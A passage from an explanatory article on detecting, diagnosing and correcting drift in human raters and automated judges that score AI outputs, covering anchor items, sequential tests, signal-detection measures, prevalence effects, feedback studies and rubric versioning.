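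Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, with its alarm level set to give about 10% false alarms. The test kept to that rate but caught the update in only 8% of the assistant streams and 40% of the summary streams. With a stricter judge, it caught 65% and 100%, respectively. A CUSUM tuned to the size of the shift might have done better, but teams usually don't know that size in advance.

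### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Li's monitor also watches the product's ordinary scores and raises a separate alarm when they fall. It combines the two alarms into a verdict:

- If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set waiting period after the product alarm, the judge has changed.
- If the product alarm goes off and the anchor alarm stays silent through the waiting period, the product has gotten worse.

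Because the anchor items are fixed, a worse product lowers only the scores on new answers if the judge hasn't changed. A stricter judge lowers the scores on the anchors as well.

But if the anchor alarm goes off too late, the monitor can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used the sparse setup, with 50 anchor items and one re-scored after every 20 ordinary items. The product alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm, so the monitor wrongly reported a product change in 48 of 60 assistant streams and 58 of 60 summary streams. With 200 anchor items and one re-scored after every five ordinary items, it did so in none of the assistant streams and five of the summary streams. A team that scores more of its product's ordinary outputs will get faster product alarms, so it also has to re-score anchor items more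 often.

Waiting longer before attributing a change in scores to the product also helps. Li made the judge stricter with new instructions, such as reserving the top score for flawless work. The monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 assistant streams with a waiting period of 50 items, and in ten with a waiting period of 300. The longer wait didn't cause more false alarms about the judge, but it would delay the response when the product had gotten worse.

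In half of those 120 streams, the product had also gotten worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there. That is reasonable because nobody can trust the product's scores until the judge is fixed. But a team that stops at this verdict could miss a real fault in its product, so it needs to rescore the recent outputs once it has a reliable judge.

### Raters who remember

A team could run the same test on human evaluators, but people, unlike an automated judge, can remember the scores they gave before. In Li's streams, the judge re-scored anchor items 240 times, drawing from a pool of 200. A person who scored 100 items a day would finish a stream in about three weeks and would see many anchor items twice. Someone who recognizes an item may repeat the earlier score, which would hide drift, so the team needs a larger pool and a longer gap before any item returns.

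The test is also less precise with people. Li could calculate the judge's usual difference exactly because the judge had scored all 200 anchor items before monitoring started. A person can't score every anchor item beforehand without spoiling those items for later, so a team has to estimate that person's usual difference from a sample.

Raters also vary from day to day. The exam data in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* show individual raters' accuracy rising and falling considerably, with no overall trend. The betting test's guarantee requires the average difference to stay exactly the same, so a few bad days could trigger the test even if the rater's long-term standard hasn't moved. A team can reduce this problem by testing only for shifts larger than some margin, such as 0.1 points.

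For a small panel, a weekly CUSUM for each rater and another for the panel average should be enough, and both can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The betting test is more useful for an automated judge, which can score hundreds of anchor items with little effort and may change suddenly.

### Benchmark essays in AP English

*Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) describes the use of anchor items in live scoring of an Advanced Placement (AP) exam. Each essay received only one rating, so there was no second score to compare it with. The researchers therefore had a panel of very experienced raters choose benchmark essays and agree on a score for each. During the scoring session, the raters received copies of these essays along with their usual work. The researchers also recorded when each rater started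 and finished every packet, so they could order the scores by time.

The benchmark essays served as both anchor items and a linking set.

Wolfe and colleagues looked for three kinds of drift. A rater's severity may change, which shows up in the average difference. A rater may also become less accurate, making more errors in both directions, or start using the scale differently, for example by avoiding the top and bottom scores. Some raters' accuracy changed on the 2002 exam, and Myford and Wolfe also found changes in how some raters used the scale.

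The average difference can miss that last kind of drift. Suppose a rater starts giving a 4 to outputs that deserve a 5 and a 2 to outputs that deserve a 1. If the anchor set has equal numbers of both, the average difference is still zero, but the best systems will score too low and the worst too high, so the gap between them will shrink. A team can catch this by calculating the average difference separately for each reference score.

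### Having new raters rescore old answers

Exam programs call the rescoring of old answers *trend scoring*. Comparing each answer's old and new scores and testing whether the average has moved can falsely indicate drift.

Suppose 1,000 outputs consist of 900 that deserve a pass and 100 that deserve a fail, and every rater gets 10% of each kind wrong. In January, raters pass 820 and fail 180. Half of those 180 fails are mistakes. In April, equally good raters rescore a sample:

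| Sample of 100 outputs | Fail changed to pass | Pass changed to fail | Apparent shift | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion: 18 fails and 82 passes | 9 | 9 | None | 82% |
| Balanced: 50 fails and 50 passes | 25 | 5 or 6 | About 20 points more lenient | About 70% |

April's raters look lenient even though nobody's standard has changed, because the balanced sample contains far more of January's mistaken fails, which April's raters correct. Agreement also drops, but only because the team chose a different mix of outputs. Donoghue and colleagues show that sampling this way distorts both exact agreement and the usual test of averages, and that the same problem can arise when one automated scoring system checks another's work.

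Still, extra examples of rare scores are useful. If only 2% of outputs received the lowest score, a proportional sample of 100 would contain about two of them, too few to show whether raters still recognize very bad work. NAEP therefore selects half of its sample in proportion to how often each score occurs and half in equal numbers from each score.

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a comparison that works with any of these samples. It requires a second, independent score from January for some of the January outputs. The team takes all the outputs that first received a certain score and compares April's scores for them with January's second scores. In the example, January's second raters passed half of the outputs that the first raters had failed. If April's raters also pass half, their standard hasn't changed, but if they pass 70%, they have become more lenient.

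This gives one comparison for each original score. The best way that Donoghue and Sgammato found to combine them is:

E = Σwₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σwₖ²sₖ²)

Here x̄ₖ is the average April score for outputs that first received score k, ȳₖ is the average second score such outputs received in January, and sₖ is the standard error of the difference between these averages. The weight wₖ reflects how common score k was in January. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is evidence of drift at the 5% level.

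They tested this and several alternatives on simulated scores, with 1,000 runs for each of 78,750 combinations of conditions. The usual paired t-test raised far too many false alarms with balanced samples and tended to raise too many with mixed ones. It was reliable only when the sample had the same proportion of each score as the original set. The recommended test had a false-alarm rate of about 2% with every kind of sample, and it detected drift in 79% of cases on average. A version that used only the order of the scores did almost as well, at 78%. Samples of 50 often missed moderate shifts.

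An AI team has to plan ahead to use this method, because if nobody gives some outputs a second score in January, there will be nothing to compare April's scores with. Hidden repeats of outputs that one person scored earlier can also mislead. If a team picks mostly outputs that the rater once failed, some of those fails will have been mistakes, and the rater will seem to have become more lenient. Anchor items are less vulnerable to this problem because reference scores that several experts agreed on contain fewer mistakes.

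### How large drift usually is

In professional exam marking, drift across a whole panel tends to be small. The 1,329 raters in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* were off by an average of about 0.16 points on their first day with a question, and that average hardly changed on later days. Because it is an average of absolute differences, it can't rule out a small shared shift, but a large shift would probably have increased it.

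Measurement Inc. did use signed differences over three years of a similar exam program. Its raters stayed fairly steady in mathematics and became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some criteria and moderately more lenient on others. Such changes can partly cancel out in a student's total score, which hardly moved. They wouldn't cancel out for an AI team that reports accuracy and tone separately, so it should chart each criterion.

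Automated judges can shift much more. The stricter instructions in Li's experiment lowered scores for the overall quality of summaries by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Twenty-one anchor items would usually be enough to detect a shift of 0.5 points when the standard deviation is 0.8, and fewer would be enough to detect a shift of 0.9.

Typical drift among people who rate AI outputs is unknown, so a team should base the size of the drift it tests for on the decision it has to make. Suppose it wants to know whether a new version is 0.2 points better than an old one that was scored in a different month. A drift of 0.2 could create or hide the whole improvement. To detect a drift that small, the team would need at least 126 anchor items, which ten raters can score in three days. It could also mix saved outputs from the old version into the new batch and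 have the same raters score both, so that any drift between the months affects both versions equally.

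## Finding the cause of an alarm and correcting for it

When anchor scores set off an alarm, the team has to find the cause before correcting for it, because a break will help a tired rater but not one who has drifted. The team should first check whether somebody replaced part of the anchor set, reworded the rubric, or entered a wrong reference score. If the alarm disappears when two or three anchor items are left out, the team should check those items before questioning the rater.

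### Working out d′ and c

Suppose a rater normally flags 80% of the flawed anchor items and 20% of the sound ones. Two different changes could make this rater miss more flaws:

| | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Tired | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Drifted lenient | 60% | 7% | 1.73 | 0.61 |

In the first row, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Their difference, d′, is 1.68, and c, which is minus half their sum, is zero. In the last row, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.07) is −1.48, so d′ is 1.73 and c is about 0.61.

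The tired rater misses 35% of the flaws and the lenient one misses 40%, so a team with only flawed anchor items could hardly tell the two raters apart. The team can tell them apart by also including sound items. The tired rater flags more sound items than before, because good and bad outputs have become harder for that rater to distinguish. The lenient rater flags far fewer sound items and can still distinguish good outputs from bad as well as ever.

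Real fatigue doesn't always fit this pattern, since time on task can also raise the threshold, as it seemed to for the mammogram readers. The team can see what changed from the two numbers, but it needs the timing to know whether rest will reverse the change.

It also needs many anchor items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the tired rater's fall in d′, a team needs about 70 flawed and 70 sound items from early in the rater's sessions, and as many from late in them. At five anchor items a day, one rater would take 56 working days to score them all. Ten raters would take six days, but the result would describe the panel rather than any one person. Detecting the lenient rater's change in threshold takes somewhat fewer items, about 50 of each kind before the change and 50 of each after.

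If a rater flags every flawed item, the proportion flagged is 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items in each count, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

### When the change appears, and in whom

| What the anchor results show | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One rater gets worse late in sessions and recovers after a break | Fatigue | Compare early and late items over several weeks |
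| One rater changes between sessions and stays changed | Drift | Ask the rater to explain some recent scores |
| One rater is less accurate after weeks away | Forgetting | Look at the rater's first days back after earlier absences |
| Every rater changes in the same week | A new rubric, anchor set or scoring page | Look up what the team changed that week |
| Every rater changes gradually | A shared reaction to the system, or a shared informal rule | Have outside raters score the same items |
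| Raters miss one type of failure and still catch the rest | A blind spot, or a vague rule | Read what the rubric says about that type |
| A rater misses every type of failure more often | Lower sensitivity or a higher threshold | Look at the sound items |
| Anchor scores hold steady and the system's scores change | The system changed, or raters recognize the anchor items | Try anchor items that nobody has seen |

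An alarm can have two causes at once. Suppose a rater catches 80% of flaws in the morning and 72% in the afternoon in January, but 70% and 62% in April. The eight-point afternoon dip is probably fatigue, and it was already present in January. The ten-point fall from January to April appears even in the morning, when the rater is fresh, so rest won't fix it. The simplest way to separate the two causes is to compare work the rater did while rested in each month.

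### How a better system can change its raters

Raters' standards may also shift because the system they score has improved. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After the first 200, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants whose mix of dots stayed the same didn't change how they judged the dots.

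The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared with threatening faces and, in the experiment most like AI evaluation, with written research proposals. In that experiment, participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals. They rejected more of the ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

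If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, a rater may start to flag merely tactless answers as harmful after harmful advice falls from half of a chatbot's answers to 6%.

A lot of older research found the opposite. In a simulated airport search from 2007, people missed far more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explained the contradiction. They had 51 people judge dots with and without feedback, and in both conditions the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Once blue became rare, participants called fewer dots blue if they were told after every dot whether they had been right, and more dots blue if they were not. Sensitivity barely changed in either condition, so both effects were shifts in threshold.

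Lyu and colleagues think people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and suspect they have become too strict, while people with feedback notice their mistakes. The mix of mistakes changes when targets are rare. The rater in the first table, with 50 flawed outputs in 100, would miss ten flaws and raise ten false alarms. With ten flawed outputs in 100, the same rater would miss two and raise 18 false alarms. A rater who hears about all 20 mistakes will learn to flag less.

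Past feedback also mattered. In a second experiment, 48 people sorted bumpy shapes from rounded ones. Those who had just finished the feedback condition stayed cautious when the feedback stopped, and their category didn't widen. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners missed more rare matches with feedback, but showed neither this effect nor the widening without it. So raters' categories may not widen even without feedback.

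For AI evaluation, this suggests that raters are most likely to widen the category when they judge borderline outputs and never learn whether they were right. They are more likely to miss faults when they hear about their errors, especially if they hear only about false alarms. That can easily happen if developers dispute every flag but nobody disputes a pass. Most of the evidence for misses comes from tasks where people search for a hidden target, so raters who read long agent records for a rare fault probably face this risk too.

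The size of the distortion could be large. Here the same system improves from 50% flawed outputs to 6%, and the last three rows differ only in what the rater does:

| | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | All outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, 50% flawed | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| April, 6% flawed, same standard | 80% | 20% | 24% |
| April, 6% flawed, wider category | 88% | 31% | 34% |
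| April, 6% flawed, rare flaws missed | 60% | 7% | 10% |

The wider category makes the improvement look smaller than it is, while missing rare flaws makes it look larger. The second error is probably more dangerous, because the team will be pleased with the result and have no reason to check it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing known cases into ordinary work and giving immediate feedback on them, or starting with a block in which targets are common. They caution that nobody knows how well occasional feedback works. A team that tries either should use practice items that are separate from its anchor items.

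### Rest and time away

Giving the rater a break is the easiest response to an alarm, and it also tests whether fatigue is the cause. If the rater's anchor scores recover after breaks, the team should shorten the sessions and not try to change the rater's standard.

A long absence may reduce accuracy, however. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, modeled the accuracy of people who score essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Raters' live scoring was less accurate the more days had passed since their last session. The gap itself may not be the cause, since people who score rarely may be less accurate for other reasons. Still, it takes little time for someone returning from three weeks' vacation to reread the rubric and score ten practice items before starting.

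### Whether feedback works

The next easiest response is to tell raters how they are scoring. The evidence on this is mixed, and the best-known attempt to test it during live scoring failed. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated raters' severity over five successive periods of scoring essays for California's Golden State Examination. They gave the results to table leaders, who each passed them on to a group of raters, and planned to compare raters who received feedback with those who didn't. They believed the comparison failed because of contamination among the table leaders. A leader who has learned what strict scoring looks like can't easily keep that from the other raters.

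The same raters drifted toward the average severity, whether or not that average was right.

In *"On the same page"?*, Sturman, Ostini and colleagues (2017) gave written feedback to 16 family doctors who examined medical students in Brisbane. Each examiner received a summary of everyone's ratings over the past 18 months, with a private code to find their own. The doctors liked the feedback, but the researchers found no significant effect after adjusting for case difficulty. On one of the two types of case, strict examiners did become more generous, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Lenient examiners didn't become significantly stricter on either type.

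This is weak evidence against feedback. Only eight examiners worked both before and after receiving it, and each examiner saw only some of the cases, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of examiner strictness from that of case difficulty. They also report that examiners became worse at judging their own severity, but I would not rely on that finding.

The examiners rated themselves on a scale from very lenient to very stringent. If they judged themselves accurately, those who rated themselves as more stringent should have given students lower marks. This negative correlation appeared only after the feedback, so the examiners had become better at judging their own stringency, unless the researchers reversed one of the scales.

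Trials with new raters are more encouraging. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive individual feedback once, twice or never. Raters in both feedback groups ended up differing less in severity than those who received none. Raters who received feedback twice also scored more consistently than those who received it once, and they kept their improvement in severity.

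Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, gave newly trained raters immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored. The feedback made them more accurate in two experiments. A form listing a response's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation of the correct score. Attali proposes collecting the scores and explanations for this feedback from other raters during ordinary scoring. This takes little extra work, but if those raters share an error, every new rater would learn it from them.

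The feedback that worked was individual or immediate and went to beginners. The Brisbane doctors were mostly experienced and received one summary that compared them with each other. Any of these differences could explain the results. But the raters surveyed for *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* also wanted feedback that was immediate, brief and specific about why a score was wrong. Telling a rater "You passed this answer, but the second citation doesn't exist" is more useful than telling them "you are 0.3 points lenient."

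A team can easily misjudge whether feedback worked, because raters who set off an alarm partly through bad luck will score closer to the reference scores next month with or without it. If several raters need correcting, the team can give feedback to a random half, compare the two halves two weeks later, and then give feedback to the rest.

### Retraining with exemplars

Retraining takes longer, since raters have to practice. *Rater training*, a controlled study, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and that feedback on those ratings improved it further. Just rereading scored examples is probably a poor use of the time. The rater should score each example first, then see the correct score and the reason for it. Most of the examples should come from the part of the scale where the rater has gone wrong, since someone who passes borderline answers too readily, for instance,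 won't learn much from obvious failures.

In *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, Choi and Wolfe (2020) found that an extra session with a mentor raised new essay raters' accuracy by about 6% on calibration essays, which raters score to qualify for work. The gain was smaller on essays used to monitor their live scoring. Their analysis suggests that calibration had already kept out the raters who weren't ready, which left less room for improvement.

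Training can also make raters more consistent without making them equally severe. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, raters ranked students more consistently after training, but the differences in their severity grew. A team should check both d′ and c after retraining, using anchor items that weren't part of the retraining.

### Rescoring the affected work

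Feedback and retraining only help with future scores. Outputs a rater has already scored may need rescoring. The first decision is how far back to go, and a cumulative-sum chart gives a rough starting date.

Rescoring only the passes of a rater who became too lenient is a good way to find dangerous outputs the rater missed, but it spoils the comparison with other months. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the lenient rater from the first table flags 60 of these and 63 sound ones. A second rater, with the usual rates of 80% and 20%, then rescores the 877 passes. If the two raters' mistakes are unrelated, the second will flag another 32 flawed outputs and about 167 sound ones. The total is 322 flags, compared with 260 if the second rater had scored all the outputs alone, mostly because sound outputs had two chances to be flagged by mistake.

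For a fair comparison, the team should replace all the scores from the affected period. If that costs too much, it can have steady raters rescore a random sample of 200 outputs, mixed with other work so that the raters don't know which ones are being rechecked. If the average score barely changes, the team can keep the original scores.

### Adjusting the numbers

A team can also correct results without looking at the outputs again. If a rater has become 0.4 points more lenient, the team can subtract 0.4 from that rater's recent scores, or use a many-facet Rasch model to adjust the whole panel at once. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* distinguishes corrections for drift, which make new scores comparable to old ones, from models of rater error, which estimate the most accurate score for each response. Correcting for drift does not fix mistakes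 in the old standard.

For pass-or-fail ratings, anchor items give this correction:

share flawed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The rater with the wider category flagged 34.4% of outputs in April, with a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. The formula gives (0.344 − 0.31) / (0.88 − 0.31), or 6%, which is correct.

Unfortunately, when flaws are rare, the formula is very sensitive to errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the team had estimated that rate at 28%, the result would have been 11%, and at 34% it would have been below 1%. The team would need about 900 scores on sound anchors to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. The formula also doesn't identify which outputs are flawed, so if a tired rater has mixed up good and bad answers, only rescoring will separate them.

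### Removing a rater

Sturman and colleagues cite some earlier researchers who concluded that doctors might be impervious to training and recommended excluding the outliers. An AI team has reasons to be slower to exclude raters. A rater who disagrees with everyone may have noticed something the others miss, so somebody should read the disputed outputs first. Removing the strictest rater also raises the panel's average, which will look like an improvement in the system. And if a team keeps removing whoever disagrees, the remaining raters will share the same blind spots.

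Removing a rater makes sense when they still fail on fresh anchor items after feedback and retraining. The removal can cover only some kinds of task, since someone who can't judge medical summaries may still be good at judging code.

### The gain that disappeared

A Duke University study shows that a correction can change a conclusion, and that the correction itself can be unreliable. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, so it served as a control. Participants didn't know that one idea would be repeated.

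Between the rounds, the team tuned an automated judge to the first round's ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but ratings of the unchanged control rose by 0.44, so the increase doesn't show that the tuning worked.

corrected gain = (AI ideas after − AI ideas before) − (control after − control before)

With the rounded figures, that is 0.29 − 0.44, or −0.15. The exact figure was −0.156, and the apparent gain had vanished.

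The correction relies on the control's rise, though, which may have been chance, since its 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. The rise varied from 0.31 to 0.48 depending on how the researchers treated outliers, and it was statistically significant only under some treatments. The corrected gain had an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which contains both zero and the original 0.29. The study therefore can't show that the tuning failed, only that the raw gain wasn't good evidence of success.

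Other unchanged ideas in the study moved less than the control. In a separate test, 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and the average rose by 0.13, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. In the main study, an average of 2.78 of the six AI ideas happened to appear in both rounds. Excluding these increased the raw gain from 0.29 to 0.57. If the averages combine in proportion, ratings of the repeated AI ideas hardly changed, which weakens the claim that the scientists' general standard had risen.

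(Without the repeated ideas, the corrected gain was 0.12, also well within the range of chance.)

The control's score may have risen for a reason that doesn't apply to the AI ideas. The control came from a published, cited paper and scored much higher than the AI ideas, so reading more AI ideas may have made it look better by contrast. Subtracting the control's increase assumes that the AI ideas' scores would have risen by the same amount. An AI team can make that assumption safer by choosing anchor items that resemble the outputs whose scores it wants to correct.

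Correcting one person's scores requires much more data. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points, and a change involves two ratings, so the smallest change that counts as real for one person is:

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

On an 11-point scale, a scientist could change their rating of the same idea from 3 to 7 without clearly having changed their mind. If the errors on different ideas are independent, the smallest detectable change is divided by the square root of the number of control ideas. Detecting a one-point change in one person would take about 20 control ideas in each round. At the survey's pace of seven ideas in 20 to 30 minutes, rating them would add an hour or more.

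The panel's average is easier to correct because individual errors partly cancel. Even so, 63 people would need about seven controls each, instead of one, for an 80% chance of detecting a shared shift of 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more controls would have helped, but say they used only one to avoid tiring participants and get more responses.

### When raters are right to change

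A shift in evaluators' standards is sometimes an improvement rather than an error to correct. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Like the shopper, a team choosing the best chatbot available today can let its expectations rise with the market, but a team tracking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice needs the same definition of "dangerous" every month.

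Raters may also change because they have learned what the task requires. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automated checks for a language model that picked out the names of people, companies and other things from tweets. Grading outputs as good or bad changed the practitioners' criteria, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five practitioners wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

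One participant had to decide whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet said "#Nike", a question that no rubric written in advance would have covered. The participant remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades. This would have raised an agreement statistic even though the participant believed the output was fine.

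Other changes in the study are harder to defend. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. They may have realized that the original rule was stricter than any user needed, or they may have relaxed it only because the model kept failing it.

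To check whether a change like this is drift, a team can ask whether the rater can state the new rule in a sentence, whether the reason for it concerns users or only what the system usually does, and whether the rater would apply it to last year's outputs too. It also helps to show the old and new rules to someone who hasn't seen the system's outputs. If that person sees no reason for the change, it's probably drift.

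Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because they depend on the outputs people happen to see, and a new model produces new kinds of outputs. They compare this to courts, which keep refining the law as new cases arrive. Their participants spent one session on a task that wasn't their own, so the study is better evidence about how criteria form than about how they change over a year. One participant thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which seems a sensible minimum.

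### Giving the rubric a version number

A legitimate change still breaks the comparison with older scores, so the team should make it openly and on a fixed date. Raters who think the rubric is wrong should go on using it and report the problem until then. When the team adopts a change, it should:

1. Save the old rubric, and give the new one a version number, a date and a written reason for each change.
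2. Have the experts score every anchor item again under the new version, without looking at the old reference scores, and keep both sets.
3. Record the rubric version with every score from then on.
4. Have raters score a random sample of saved outputs from earlier months under the new version.

The two sets of reference scores show how much of a shift is due to the rubric. Suppose the panel's average on the anchor items falls from 3.5 in January to 3.1 in April. If the experts' average on the same items is 3.5 under version 1 and 3.2 under version 2, the new rubric accounts for 0.3 of the fall. The other 0.1, if it's more than chance, is a change in the raters. Without the second set of reference scores, the whole panel would seem to have become 0.4 points too strict, and the team might retrain raters for a shift that came mostly from the new rubric.

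The experts may have drifted too, so their batch should include some items that the new rules don't affect. If the scores on those items have also fallen, something besides the rubric has changed.

The outputs saved in the fourth step are used to compare systems scored under different versions. For example, last year's model might have averaged 3.6 under version 1, and this year's might average 3.5 under version 2. If last year's saved outputs average 3.2 under version 2, the new model is 0.3 points better, although the first two averages make it seem slightly worse.

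Many changes to a rubric affect only a few outputs, so the team has less to rescore. For example, a new rule about hashtags can't change the score of a tweet that has none. The team can search its saved outputs for tweets with hashtags, rescore only those, and keep the other scores, as long as its raters' standard on everything else hasn't changed.
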